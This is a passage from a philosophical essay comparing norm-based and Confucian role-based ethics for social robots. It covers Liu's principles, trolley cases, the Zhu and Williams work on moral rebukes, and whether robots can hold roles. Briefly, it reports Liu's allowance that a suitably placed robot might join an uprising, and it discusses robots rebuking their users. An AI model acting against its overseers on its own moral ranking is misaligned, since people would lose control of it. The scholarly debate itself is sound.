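Another option is to drop explicit norms and let the robot learn from people's behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers people's goals from their actions. Arnold and Scheutz give a counterexample in which a distracted pedestrian is about to step in front of a truck. A robot that has seldom seen anyone push another person, and never in a situation like this, has no incentive to push him out of the way. They also doubt that human ratings of a model's answers would be enough, and ask whether a machine would need 100 examples, 1,000 or more to learn "wait for your turn".

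This part of the argument rests on thought experiments and now seems dated. A current language model could probably explain why the twelve crates abuse the express lane. It is harder to establish whether a robot using the model would act on that understanding while mopping an aisle.

The objection has little force against Kant, who tests a person's maxim, which includes the purpose of the act. A man who stays silent out of spite has a different maxim from one who stays silent out of courtesy. The objection does apply to norms as psychologists have written them for robots, and even more to a list of forbidden acts. Arnold and Scheutz propose combining common-sense inference with learning from data, but they describe this as a challenge for the field and do not present a working system.

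### The same act in different relationships

Most people would think a mother cruel if she could easily feed her hungry child and didn't, but they usually wouldn't blame a restaurant owner for not feeding a hungry person who isn't paying. *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments* (Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) uses this contrast to introduce two experiments on how far moral judgement depends on relationships.

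In the first study, 423 Americans, representative of the country in age, race and gender, rated how far each of 20 common relationships should serve functions such as care, hierarchy, reciprocity and mating. Positive scores meant that the relationship should serve the function, and negative scores meant that it should not. The relationship between boss and employee averaged 85 for hierarchy and 8 for care, while that between housemates averaged 87 for reciprocity and −4 for hierarchy. Earp and colleagues call these expectations relational norms.

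In the second study, 1,320 other Americans judged how wrong twelve everyday acts would be, including refusing a reasonable order and walking away from someone who is crying. Each participant judged all twelve acts within one of ten relationships, and the researchers told them nothing about the functions. The first group's expectations predicted these judgements, explaining 30% of the variation on their own, compared with 8% for how likely people thought the act was to happen. They also did better than models based on how close, interdependent or genetically related the two people were.

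The prediction failed for reciprocity. How much reciprocity people expected in a relationship did not predict how wrong they found breaches of it (the correlation was −0.10). Earp and colleagues suspect that they had combined two things under one name, the tit-for-tat exchange of buyers and sellers and the mutual care of friends. Their correction, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2024), *Author Correction*, fixed many of the statistics and reversed one secondary finding. People judged an act more harshly when it weakened several functions at once, but the original text had stated the opposite. The main conclusions did not change.

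Children make similar distinctions. In *Young children's moral judgments depend on the social relationship between agents*, Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello told pairs of four- and six-year-olds stories about someone who could help a child only by making a sacrifice, such as giving up their own water. The six-year-olds expected more help from a parent than from another child. The children also justified their answers with statements like "She has to help" more often when the helper was a parent.

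A norm can include a relationship in its conditions, as does the norm that a mother *has to* help. Malle and colleagues already treat roles as part of the context, and a deontologist can hold that all parents must feed their children, which is a universal rule even though it binds only parents. The evidence therefore doesn't count against norms as such, but it may be a problem for programs whose rules leave relationships out. For example, a robot whose rule is to obey every reasonable order will obey a visitor as readily as its supervisor.

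Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, apply the same model to machines. They imagine a lonely user who confides in a chatbot, which replies that it can't discuss his personal life and that he should look for help elsewhere. The reply would be reasonable from a maths tutor and badly wrong from an app that screens for mental illness. But people may not treat a machine as they would treat a human in the same role. They might find it natural to comfort a robot friend that simulated sadness, or absurd because the robot feels nothing. Earp and colleagues make predictions about such cases and leave the experiments to a separate research programme.

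The model also defines each function mainly by if-then rules, so the psychologists who have done most to show that relationships matter express their own findings as norms. They warn that the model is descriptive, explaining what people expect of a boss or a wife without implying that the expectation is right. The 2021 paper mentions earlier research in which American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives thought the reverse. A robot needs some further basis for choosing between these views, or for deciding not to get involved.

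### Individualism, care and justice

Henry Rosemont and Roger Ames, the philosophers behind Confucian role ethics, object to the view of the person that they find underlying Western moral theories. As Rosemont (2011) describes that view in *Confucian Role Ethics*, a person's worth comes from the capacity to choose freely and rationally, not from facts nobody chooses, such as their parents or native language. Everyone has that capacity, so moral principles should apply to everyone regardless of age, family or background. Rosemont grants that this is a strong argument for universal rules but rejects its starting point, that people exist first as individuals and then enter into relationships.

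Rosemont and Ames also think the starting point does political harm. In *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016), they argue that a libertarian who treats freedom as the basis of justice can reject any redistribution of wealth as immoral, and that opponents who share this premise have no decisive answer. Williams and colleagues apply the criticism to robotics. They argue that under deontology individual liberty matters above all else, and so selfishness is valued over attention to other people's needs. In their view, roboticists who want a more caring and just society should design robots from a different philosophy.

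This misdescribes Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he considers a prosperous man who sees others struggling and decides not to help them. Kant argues that the man cannot consistently will that everyone live by this policy, because he will sometimes need help himself. Helping others is therefore a duty. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant also allows people to do more for those close to them. But he doesn't settle how much help a person owes or to whom, which a care robot needs to know when two patients call at once.

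Kantians have also written about roles. On Christine Korsgaard's account, as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, people take on identities such as engineer or child, each with its duties, and should adopt only roles that Kant's principle permits. If the duties of two roles conflict, a person may be free to give up one of the roles. Zhu and colleagues object that the moral weight comes from Kant's theory and not from the roles. That is a fair description, but deriving a duty to one's child from something other than the role does not make the duty weaker.

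In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross, a British philosopher whom textbooks usually class as a deontologist, criticised theories that treat other people only as possible beneficiaries of one's actions. Other people may also be one's creditor, spouse, child or friend, and Ross held that each of these relationships is the source of a duty. His list of duties includes keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, acting justly, helping others, improving oneself and not doing harm. He called these *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one holds unless a weightier duty overrides it.

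The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson adapted this approach for robots that look after older people. Wen cites their 2011 paper, *A Prima Facie Duty Approach to Machine Ethics and Its Application to Elder Care*, as an example of deontological work. Their robot reminds a patient to take medicine and has duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. If the patient refuses, the robot has to decide whether to accept this, remind the patient again later or notify a doctor. At first, respect for autonomy carries the most weight, but the balance shifts as the hours pass and the missed dose becomes more dangerous, until the robot notifies a doctor. A learning program worked out this balance from cases on which ethicists agreed.

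Two of the three duties concern the patient's welfare, so the design hardly seems selfish. But the Andersons' robot has none of the duties that Ross, a deontologist, had traced to particular relationships eighty years earlier, such as gratitude or keeping a promise. Nothing in its three duties distinguishes the patient's daughter from a stranger who asks about the dose.

The charge of individualism, that norm-based theories treat people as isolated choosers, fails against norms in the psychological sense, which exist only because a community shares them. A list of rules in a program doesn't imply any particular view of the person either. It could, for example, include a rule to help anyone who has fallen over.

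The breadth of the charge of individualism is another reason to doubt that designers can learn much about norms from it. Rosemont and Ames extend it to care ethics, Marxism, and thinkers such as Alasdair MacIntyre and Michael Sandel, who are known partly for criticizing individualism. An objection this broad can't be a reason to avoid rules in particular. *Against Individualism and Comparing the Philosophies of Rosemont*, a review article, finds that MacIntyre and Sandel share much of Rosemont's outlook, and notes that Rosemont admits he may be "unfair" to individualism.

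Ross doesn't answer the deepest part of the Confucian view, which concerns what a person is. For Ross, people have relationships, whereas for Rosemont and Ames a person consists of them and becomes someone else on marrying or losing a parent. The disagreement is real, but it is less clear what a robot should do differently depending on who is right, since both sides would tell it to treat the daughter as a daughter.

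### Becoming good

Wen contrasts norm-based theories, which concern what is good or bad, with role-based theories, which concern how to become good. People can learn from a rule against lying what to avoid, but not how to become someone who is seldom tempted to lie.

Rosemont does offer some rules of thumb, which are to be reverent, caring and obedient with the elderly, and to nurture the young and set them an example. But he says nobody learns these as principles in childhood. He learned how to behave towards grandmothers in general through many affectionate dealings with his own. Rosemont and Ames similarly hold that people become good by matching their conduct to the examples of those around them, not by applying abstract principles.

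Deontologists can partly answer this objection. Kant thought people had a duty to work towards their own moral perfection, and Ross included self-improvement in his list of duties. But a duty to improve does not provide a method for doing so, and writers on character, including virtue ethicists and Confucians, say more about method. *Role ethics as virtue ethics?* questions Ames and Rosemont's claim that virtue ethics still rests on the individual, and points out that the modern revival of virtue ethics began as a reaction against many of the same features of deontology that role ethicists criticize. This objection to rules is therefore not by itself a reason to prefer roles.

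A robot's ability to learn does not answer this objection. The teaching game in which hospital staff correct a robot's plans would steadily improve its grasp of the ward's norms, but that would only make it better at meeting the ward's expectations. Suppose the staff habitually talk over confused patients as if they weren't in the room. The robot would observe that the demand for respect towards these patients was weak and would store a low force for it. Further lessons from the same staff would make that record more accurate but would not make the robot morally better.

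Coggins and Steinert argue that robots bound by current norms may preserve outdated or oppressive practices and get in the way of people who want to change them. Arnold and Scheutz reply that changing a practice can itself depend on norms. For example, a nurse who objects to how her colleagues talk can appeal to a norm of dignity that they accept everywhere else in the hospital.

A robot with explicit norms could detect that a ward's bad habit conflicts with another norm, but it would still have to decide which to follow. If it weighed each by the force the ward attaches to it, it might well choose the bad habit, since the habit is strong there. This is a serious gap in the psychological account and in any program that takes its norms from a community in this way. Deontologists avoid the problem because they can say that the whole ward is wrong.

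## Robots that reason from roles

A role ethicist would say that nurses who talk over confused patients are failing in their role, and would expect them to improve by watching good nurses. Qin Zhu, Tom Williams, Ruchen Wen and their colleagues have tried to apply this approach to robots. They draw mainly on the Confucian role ethics of Ames and Rosemont, who wrote about people with families and feelings, so it isn't obvious how much of it applies to a machine.

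### Persons as the roles they live

Ames and Rosemont start from the *Analects*, the sayings and conversations of Confucius (551–479 BCE), and later Confucians such as Mencius. They define human beings as "the sum of the roles we live in consonance with our fellows", a phrase that Zhu and colleagues quote. In *Confucian Robot Ethics*, Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019) illustrate the idea by saying that it is hard to call a human being a person if she is the only one in the world.

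The word "father" describes how a man is related to a child and implies what he ought to do for her. Early Confucians singled out five relationships of this kind: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. The family comes first because people learn there how to treat everyone else. A devoted child is a model for the loyal minister, and Mencius held that the concern people develop in close relationships can extend to strangers.

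*Li*, or ritual, covers ceremonies for ancestors and everyday practices such as greeting people. *Ren*, which translators render as benevolence, goodness or humaneness, is the central virtue, and people express it through *li*. A nurse who knocks and says good morning before entering a patient's room is observing a small ritual, and it expresses *ren* if she does it out of regard for the patient. If she says the words while looking at her phone, a Confucian would think the greeting didn't express *ren*. Ames adds that nobody becomes benevolent alone. The nurse can develop the virtue only together with her patients.

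Moral cultivation is a cycle of observation, reflection and practice. A new father watches how other parents treat their children, considers whether their conduct is appropriate, and applies what he has learned with his own daughter. He then observes her reactions and continues from there. Someone who continues this practice may become a *junzi*, an exemplary person, and finally a sage. Unlike the robot in the hospital teaching game, the father is supposed to ask whether the people he learns from are worth imitating.

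Other scholars read the same texts as care ethics or virtue ethics. Care ethics, a feminist philosophy, puts concern for others ahead of autonomy and rules. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Ann Pang-White, who finds that Confucianism similarly emphasises affection, sensitivity to context, and the connection between family life and government. Scholars who favour the virtue ethics reading compare the *junzi* with Aristotle's ideal of a flourishing life.

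Care ethics, virtue ethics and role ethics often recommend the same conduct, but they start from different considerations. If a nurse has a frightened patient, a care ethicist would begin with what the patient needs, and a virtue ethicist with whether the nurse is kind and honest, traits she would bring to any other relationship. A role ethicist would begin with what a good nurse does for her patient, and would treat goodness as something that develops in their relationship. Role ethics also covers relationships that aren't mainly about affection, such as that between ruler and minister, and it gives more importance to family and ritual.

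A role is something definite that a programmer can store in a robot, whereas Williams and colleagues find it less clear how to put care ethics or virtue ethics into computational form.

### Why roles might suit robots

A robot, unlike a person, usually starts out with a job. Zhu and colleagues point out that designers of social robots always imagine a relationship between the robot and its users, whether or not they think of this as an ethical decision. They cite Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, who argue that social robots such as Paro, a robotic seal, can truly interact only with other agents, not with objects. If a robot exists for the sake of a relationship, it seems natural to look to that relationship for its duties.

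The philosopher JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, adds an argument from safety. She thinks designers should build a powerful machine for a specific role, and calls a "universal robot" a mistake. A care robot should look after its patient and leave others to decide whether the patient's life is worth continuing. Confucius similarly told officials not to meddle in the business of posts they didn't hold.

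Zhu and colleagues argue that a robot aware of its own role can keep to the tasks people expect of it and explain why it does them, and that a robot aware of the roles of people around it can better understand what they need. For example, when someone asks for a patient's chart, it matters whether that person is the patient's doctor or a window repairer.

However, a job description is not a role in Ames and Rosemont's sense, because they deny that preset standards determine what a role requires. What a good daughter does depends on her particular mother and on how the two have lived together, so nobody could list it in advance. Deriving a robot's duties from its assigned role is closer to the professional ethics of an engineer or a lawyer than to Confucian family life.

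Zhu and colleagues suggest combining norm-based and role-based ethics. In their example, a woman named Tina buys a companion robot that comes with some general duties. As it lives with her, it learns her goals, needs and habits, and refines or drops some of its original duties. Tina may also reflect on her own role towards the robot. This is a sensible plan, but a designer would still have to decide which duties the robot may never drop, such as calling an ambulance when Tina collapses, because the robot can't learn this by observing her habits.

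### Five relationships for robots

Williams and colleagues think only one of the five classical relationships, friendship, clearly applies to robots. They propose a different set of five as a "relational core" for social robots. Designers can add to this core for a particular setting.

| Relationship | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and ownee | Ownership; unequal | An elderly person and their personal service robot |
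| Supervisor and subordinate | Position in an organisation; unequal | An employee who gives a robot a cleaning task |
| Adept and novice | Skill or knowledge; unequal | A child who works with a robot tutor |
| Teammate and teammate | Position in an organisation; equal | An astronaut and a Robonaut, NASA's humanoid robot, doing maintenance together |
| Friend and friend | Social; equal | A child in hospital who plays with a robot companion |

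A robot can only be the ownee in the first relationship, but it could take either role in some others. The tutor is the adept in arithmetic but might be the novice when the child explains a playground game. The balance between adept and novice may also shift as the child learns.

After choosing the relationships, designers must decide who the robot has them with. An owner is normally a particular person or family, whereas a shop robot's supervisor might be anyone it can identify as a customer. Designers must also decide which actions are benevolent in each role. Williams and colleagues let designers use a utilitarian calculation or a set of norms for this. They argue that the system would still be Confucian because roles are its "bedrock", although a critic could say that its moral judgments come mostly from whatever determines which actions are benevolent.

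The new list leaves out the family, which in Confucian ethics is where people learn everything else. Liu also has a good reason for omitting filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, from her principles for robots. A robot specially devoted to its designer or its adoptive parents could be dangerous to everybody else. But without the family, three of the five relationships are about work or property and resemble an organisation chart more than the Confucian picture of moral life.

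Strangers are a bigger problem. The person in a wheelchair who was blocked by the delivery robot in Pittsburgh was not its owner, supervisor, student, teammate or friend. A person could rely on Mencius's idea that concern for family and friends extends to others, but a robot that never had such concern cannot extend it. The designer would have to add a relationship, such as that between a road user and a passer-by. But a designer could call almost any encounter a relationship, and "do not block a passer-by" would then be hard to distinguish from an ordinary norm.

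### Reasoning, speech and design review

According to Williams and colleagues, designers can use role ethics to decide how a robot should reason, what it should say and how it should act.

A robot that reasons from roles needs a record of who stands in which relationship to whom, including itself, and of what is benevolent in each role. It bases its moral judgements, decisions and simulated emotional responses on this record. The record has to change with the situation, since a doctor who breaks a leg becomes a patient, and it has to allow for doubt, since the robot may mistake a visitor for a nurse. Williams and colleagues sketched a formal notation that can express both.

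The robot can mention roles when it makes a moral point in speech, as when it refuses to take Sean's wallet because a good friend wouldn't. It can also mention them outside refusals. Williams and colleagues adapt a classification by the philosopher Karl Aschenbrenner to list six kinds of moral speech: objecting to a command or statement, accusing someone, correcting them with a sanction, defending someone who has been accused, admitting one's own fault, and forgiving. For example, if a visitor accuses a nurse of taking a patient's tablets, a ward robot might defend her by explaining that moving medicines to the locked cabinet is part of her job.

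The remaining use is in design review, where reviewers look at what the robot does and ask whether it fulfils its role and helps the people around it to become better. According to Zhu and colleagues, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has a feature that makes it respond only to people who speak politely. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong said that a Confucian could have designed the feature. This kind of review doesn't require Confucian software or engineers who have read Confucius, and reviewers could examine a robot that runs on a language model in the same way.

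Zhu and colleagues would judge even this small feature by the relationship between the child and Alexa. A father who won't answer his daughter until she says "please" may teach her something that a stranger doing the same would not, and it is unclear whether Alexa is more like the father or the stranger. Finding out would take a long study of children's manners, including how they speak to people when Alexa isn't in the room, which is much harder than counting how often a robot refuses bad orders. A virtue ethicist would ask the same question.

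### Liu's principles and the runaway trolley

Liu wrote three principles for Confucian robots in 2017, and all three reappear in her 2023 chapter. In paraphrase:

1. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role.
2. It should not impose on people what they would most dislike, if it has other options.
3. It must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless this would break either of the other principles, and must refuse to help with immoral projects.

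Each principle comes from a virtue in the *Analects*. Liu interprets loyalty as loyalty to one's role rather than to a superior. Reciprocity means not doing to others what one wouldn't want for oneself, and *ren* includes helping others to become good. In 2023 she added four more principles, which require a robot to be trustworthy, fit its decisions to the situation, be humble, and be respectful. Liu classes these principles as virtue ethics, but her first principle puts the role before everything else.

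She tests the principles on a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a robot can pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one.

Suppose the robot drives the trolley or works for the railway. Its role includes preventing accidents, so the first principle requires it to cause the least harm it can, and it pulls the lever. The third principle doesn't apply, because nobody is asking for help to become a better person. Suppose instead that the robot is a passer-by on its way to deliver a parcel. It has no role on the railway, so the first principle requires nothing. The second forbids it to impose death on the one person when it could do nothing instead, so it leaves the lever alone and the five people die.

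Liu accepts this result. When action and inaction would both harm people, she wants robots to choose inaction. Her fear is reasonable, since a robot that intervened whenever its calculations favoured doing so could do enormous damage. But in the experiments she cites, people typically chose to save the five, and few of them would call the parcel robot morally competent.

In another version of the puzzle, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Liu says that no robot may do this, whatever its role. But if the railway robot's role outweighs the second principle at the lever, it should also outweigh it on the footbridge, where the numbers are the same. The cases surely differ because a railway worker's job includes switching tracks but not throwing people off bridges, but drawing that distinction requires knowledge of the job that the principles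 don't contain.

The person who describes the role can therefore decide the outcome. Liu takes a self-driving car's role to be to keep its driver safe, so the car must not swerve into a tree to avoid a disaster involving a school bus or several pedestrians. If the manufacturer had described the role as driving safely for everyone on the road, the same principle might have required the car to swerve.

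Williams and colleagues object that Liu's principles have the same problem as Asimov's laws of robotics, which require a robot, in order of priority, to avoid injuring people or letting them come to harm, to obey orders, and to protect itself. They say nearly seventy years of research and Asimov's own stories have shown that a few universal principles are too ambiguous to control a robot and too hard to compute with.

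Liu, too, criticizes Asimov, whose first law forbids a robot either to pull the lever or to leave it alone. She cites an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, who told a robot to keep other robots, standing in for humans, from falling into a hole. The robot succeeded when one was in danger, but when two were, it dithered in almost half of the trials and let both fall in.

Liu's principles improve on Asimov's because she would give the robot a ranking of what people dislike, so it could compare harms instead of treating them all as forbidden. But the robot's choices would then depend heavily on that ranking. Liu allows that radical injustice might rank as worse than physical injury, and that a robot with a suitable role could conceivably join an uprising. A ranking also wouldn't have helped Winfield's robot if both "humans" were in equal danger, because it needed a rule for breaking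 ties.

The priorities among the virtues are also unsettled. In *Survey for Confucian Robotic Ethics project*, Liu asked people which virtue should take priority when loyalty conflicts with humaneness, or obedience with righteousness. Asking people this is a good way to learn what they would accept from a robot. Malle and colleagues collect a community's norms in the same way, so a Confucian robot that took its priorities from such answers would be partly norm-based in the psychological sense.

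Williams and colleagues would keep Liu's principles for design review. Ambiguity does less harm there, because human reviewers have time to discuss whether a particular request was immoral.

### When a robot should rebuke someone

Suppose a man asks his companion robot to help him write an anonymous message mocking a colleague. The robot could politely decline, or it could tell him that the message is cruel and that he should be ashamed. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) argue in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot* that the rebuke is sometimes right, even though it breaks the norm of politeness.

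Their argument begins with the group's own experiments on requests for clarification. Participants read about or watched someone telling a robot to destroy a computer. The room had two computers, and the robot asked only which one the person meant. Afterwards, participants believed more strongly that the robot would consider the act permissible, and they were more inclined to consider it permissible themselves. This gives a robot reason to object to bad requests, but doesn't yet show that it should be harsh.

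The argument for harshness comes from the Confucian view of friendship. Good friends in the *Analects* are demanding, and Confucius distrusted people with "a clever tongue and fine appearance". Someone who only pleases a friend lets that friend miss chances to become better. If a companion robot is like a friend, it too should care what sort of person the man is becoming.

Zhu and colleagues also think that rebukes can cultivate what Mencius called the heart of shame, one of four innate tendencies that can grow into virtues. When the robot rebukes him, the man may blush and feel his heart race, and Confucians regard such bodily reactions as part of moral learning. In time he should learn to blame himself without the robot's help. Wang Fuzhi, a seventeenth-century Confucian, taught that a slightly selfish desire recedes if blame follows immediately, so the robot should speak when it hears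 the request, before the man sends the message. It should rebuke him only if it expects this to do him good.

That last condition is more restrictive than it looks. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Ann Kronrod and colleagues, who found that blunt language is more persuasive when people already agree that an issue is important, and that polite language works better when they don't. So a harsh rebuke is likely to fail if the man thinks his message is a harmless joke. Reviewers of the paper pointed out that a reflective person might need only a polite hint. Blunt rebukes would then suit only people who accept the norm but aren't thinking about it at the moment, which may be common enough. To recognise that state, the robot would need a good model of what the man believes and feels.

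The argument also depends on the robot being a friend. Zhu and colleagues grant that a son's rebuke of his father may not work or be welcome because of the difference in power between them, and a robot is in no better position with its owner. It could still object by offering counsel rather than a rebuke, since Confucius expected loyal ministers to counsel their rulers. Zhu and colleagues expect a robot to have less moral concern for strangers than for its own teammates.

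Liu's robot, by contrast, would refuse to write the message and do nothing more. Her principles of humility and respect are meant to rule out machines that are insolent, dismissive or defiant. She also thinks a robot should help people improve only when they ask, and should not decide for itself what is good for them. Since she and Zhu's group both draw on the *Analects*, the text alone doesn't determine how a Confucian robot should talk to people.

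Williams and colleagues also warn that people may hear a robot's rebuke as its manufacturer's opinion and resent it. People listen to a blunt human friend partly because the friend is risking the friendship, and it is hard to see what a robot would be risking.

### Whether a robot can hold a role

All of this assumes that a robot can hold a role. In *Digital Confucius and Virtuous AI*, Seok (2024) considers whether "Confucian AI" is an oxymoron. Confucius said that the *junzi* is not a vessel, meaning a tool with a limited use, and a robot seems to be one. The philosopher Sor-hoon Tan, whom Seok cites, argues that AI lacks the human relationships in which Confucian virtues develop. She also objects that it replaces dealings between people with dealings between people and machines. This second objection would apply even to a robot that did its job perfectly, if a daughter visited her father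 less often because he had the robot.

Feeling is the most obvious thing a robot lacks. Zhu and colleagues say that a nurse who only knows how to follow rules can never be truly caring, because nurses become benevolent by feeling what their patients suffer. They suggest judging whether people fulfil their roles partly by their emotional investment. A robot nurse would fail on that criterion even if it turned patients over gently.

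Wong gives a more hopeful answer, which Zhu and colleagues quote. In Confucianism, people have to achieve full personhood rather than being born with it, so a robot that takes on ethically relevant roles and duties might achieve it too. Dumouchel and Damiano take nearly the opposite view, that only a robot without an assigned purpose could have moral agency comparable to a human's. If Wong is right, it doesn't matter that a robot isn't human. But he also says that achieving personhood depends on one's attitude towards the virtues, which leaves open the original question of whether a robot can have attitudes.

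Liu accepts that robots cannot have the innate moral feelings Mencius described, but thinks that behaviour based on Confucian principles would be enough to make them artificial moral agents. Seok leaves open whether a computer could reproduce the Confucian heart-mind, but thinks a system could be trained to recognise the duties of its role. He contrasts such a system with general chatbots like ChatGPT, which he thinks treat their users generically and anonymously.

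Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler ask what people owe to robots, and propose giving robots rites instead of rights. Kim explains the idea in *robots rights or rites*, a video from Communications of the ACM, the magazine that published their article in June 2023. As Seok summarizes it, they think that rights are premised on an adversarial relationship between people and machines, whereas shared rites encourage them to work as a team.

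Kim and Strudler's example is Atlas, a humanoid robot that Boston Dynamics employees kicked and pushed in a video. Someone who believes in robot rights would ask whether the kick violated the robot's rights, whereas Kim and Strudler ask what the engineer and the robot owe to their joint project. Kicking Atlas to test its balance serves the project, while kicking it for fun does not, and also corrupts the engineer's character. Similarly, a basketball player who never passes lets her team down, and we can say so without claiming that she violated a teammate's right to the ball. Kim and Strudler concede that this approach works only within something like a team, and that strangers should fall back on rights.

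They also concede that present robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to take part in rites, but they offer two reasons to think this need not rule robots out. The first is functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays the right part in producing behaviour and other mental states. If it is true, a robot that worked sufficiently like a human being would have feelings. The second is for people who reject functionalism. Many Japanese people treat mountains with respect although mountains aren't conscious, so people could respect robots in the same way. This explains how someone could have duties concerning a thing without feelings, but it doesn't show that the thing could have duties in return, because nobody expects anything of a mountain.

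Some roles need feeling much more than others. A hospital can make a robot responsible for delivering linen, and the staff can rely on it and complain when it does the job badly. For a subordinate, and perhaps for a tutor, that is most of what the role involves. But when a robot says it won't take the wallet because Sean is its friend, it implies an affection for Sean that it probably doesn't have. Confucius condemned the villager who merely appears good as a thief of virtue, and Kim and Strudler reply that robots can avoid this charge if they don't pretend to have feelings. A robot that calls itself an employee of the building can easily meet that condition, but it is hard to see how one that calls itself a friend could.

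## Whether roles need norms beneath them

Even if a robot can hold some roles, such as tutor or ward assistant, a critic can object that roles add nothing to norms. "A teacher must not give a student answers during an exam" is a norm with a role in its condition, and a robot could store it next to "be quiet when someone is asleep". If designers can rewrite every role duty this way, a role is only one more fact that can appear in a norm's condition.

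### The reduction argument

When a role ethicist derives a duty from a role, a designer can always write that duty as a norm for the role, as with the exam rule. A robot that checks its actions against a complete list of such norms will act as a robot that reasons from roles would, so a norm system can give every verdict that role ethics gives.

Zhu and colleagues want a robot to judge what is benevolent in its role instead of checking which norms forbid an act, but they accept that this judgement will be "grounded in norms encoding community consensus".

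However, norms can also be rewritten as role duties. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus (about 50–130 CE) held that everyone has a universal role as a human being, besides local roles such as friend, teacher or citizen. "Stealing is wrong" then becomes a duty that each human being has towards every other. This translation adds little, because a robot cannot use a role that everyone holds to distinguish between the people it deals with. Still, it is as valid as the translation that turned the exam duty into a norm. If that translation proved that roles were redundant, this one would prove that norms were, so neither shows whether norms explain roles or roles explain norms.

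### What the rewriting can lose

The exam norm gives the right verdict as long as the robot is the student's teacher. Suppose a school moves its tutoring robot to the canteen with next week's exam still in memory, and a student who is sitting the exam early messages it for the answers. The norm no longer applies, since the robot isn't the student's teacher, but most people would still expect it to refuse. A role ethicist who thinks the duty came from the role has to explain why it outlasts the role, perhaps by treating "former teacher" as a role too. The alternative is that the duty came from a general duty not to help people cheat, and never from the role. A robot with only the exam norm would hand over the answers, because the norm doesn't specify where the duty came from.

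The norm may also not specify whom the robot owes the duty to. Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, points out that people owe many role duties to particular others, such as their aged parents or the soldiers in their unit. The exam norm mentions the student who is taking the exam, but the teacher arguably owes it to his classmates not to help him. This doesn't change whether the robot should refuse to help, but it matters if the robot gives an answer away by mistake and has to work out who deserves an apology.

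Moreau also thinks that a duty can give rise to further duties when a weightier consideration overrides it. An officer who decides that her war is unjust may have to stop fighting, but she should still lead her soldiers to safety, make sure they have supplies and explain her decision to them. A designer could write these follow-up duties as norms about what to do after breaking the original norm, although Chisholm's puzzle about the surgeon shows that such norms need a suitable logic. But the norm "an officer must protect her soldiers" doesn't specify these duties, whereas someone who understands what an officer is to her soldiers could probably work them out.

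Whether roles help in cases nobody listed depends on what a role is. *All Together Now*, a philosophy paper that defends role duties as social conventions, describes two limits on what a convention can cover. A convention can't normally depend on people's secret motives, because others must be able to see whether they are keeping to it. It also can't normally depend on very unusual circumstances, because people learn conventions from what regularly happens. Conventions can be as intricate as a tea ceremony, but they can't cover a science-fiction scenario.

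If a role is only a set of conventions, it fails to give guidance in the same cases where a list of norms does. To handle those cases, its holder must understand what the role is for. A teacher whose student has a seizure in the exam hall can break the rule of silence without a convention about seizures, because she knows she is there to look after the students. A designer could also store "look after your students" as a norm, but DIARC couldn't check an act against such a broad norm the way it checks acts against its list of forbidden ones. The designer would still face the difficulty, but in building software to determine what the students needed.

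The aim of moral cultivation is the hardest part of role ethics to rewrite as norms. Ames, whom Zhu and colleagues quote, describes moral conduct as behaviour that "conduces to growth in the roles and relations we live together with others". A teacher could obey every rule about exams, marking and punctuality while her students learned nothing and came to hate the subject, and on Ames's view she would have done badly. Adding a norm that requires a robot to make relationships grow would not specify which acts satisfy it. Losing the aim of cultivation matters a lot for a robot tutor but hardly at all for a robot that delivers linen.

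### Where a role's duties get their force

None of this explains why a role obliges anyone. One familiar answer is that people consent to it. On the view Hardimon called standard, people acquire the duties of a job by signing on for it, and duties from roles nobody signs up for are "extremely problematic, if they exist at all". Hardimon thought this view distorted morality, while Simmons replied that a differently stated version of it is true. On the simplest version, duties that an institution merely imposes have no moral force. That would include every duty a robot has, since no robot signs a contract.

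*Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* proposes that people who identify with a role have a weighty reason to do what it demands, because they achieve meaning and self-determination by doing so. Robots seem to lack this basis too. If the force of a role depends on consent or identification, a robot nurse's duties really belong to the people who built and deployed it, though programming those duties into the robot would be just as urgent.

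On Korsgaard's Kantian account, a role binds people only if it passes Kant's test, and Zhu and colleagues note that the one role nobody can give up is that of a rational being. The philosopher Tim Dare calls such accounts derivative because they treat roles as part of the "superstructure" of morality, which rests on an ethical theory. He also doubts that chosen roles are as voluntary as they look. A student may choose to become a doctor without choosing the duties that come with the job.

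Dare thinks that roles can oblige people without an underlying theory. The designers of an institution attach duties to roles such as doctor or lawyer. Roles that nobody designed, such as father or friend, get their duties from a community's practices and its members' attitudes towards them. In Dare's example, a father who takes his child to an emergency department knows nothing about the doctor who comes in, but knows what to expect of her because he knows the norms of her role.

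This concedes more to the norm theorists than it seems to. If a community's practices and attitudes create a father's duties, those duties are norms in the psychological sense, and researchers could find them with the surveys that Malle and colleagues use. Dare would therefore accept that roles need norms of this kind beneath them, but he rejects the need for norms in the philosophical sense, the universal principles from which a Kantian derives roles.

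Moreau doubts that one explanation fits every role. Some roles do rest on a general duty, such as the duty of gratitude, which everybody has. Institutions settle what counts as fulfilling it. At a North American university, a student may thank a professor for writing her a recommendation with a moderately priced bottle of wine, but not with a 1959 Dom Pérignon or perfume.

An officer has a duty to keep her soldiers safe because the army gives her power over them. She has knowledge and authority that they lack, and the army orders them to obey her. She owes them protection even if their cause is unjust. This explanation suits robots better than consent or identification does, because a robot that controls the medicine cabinet has power over the patient whether or not it chose the job or cares about it. If a machine can't owe anybody protection, the duty can still fall on the people who gave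 it control of the cabinet.

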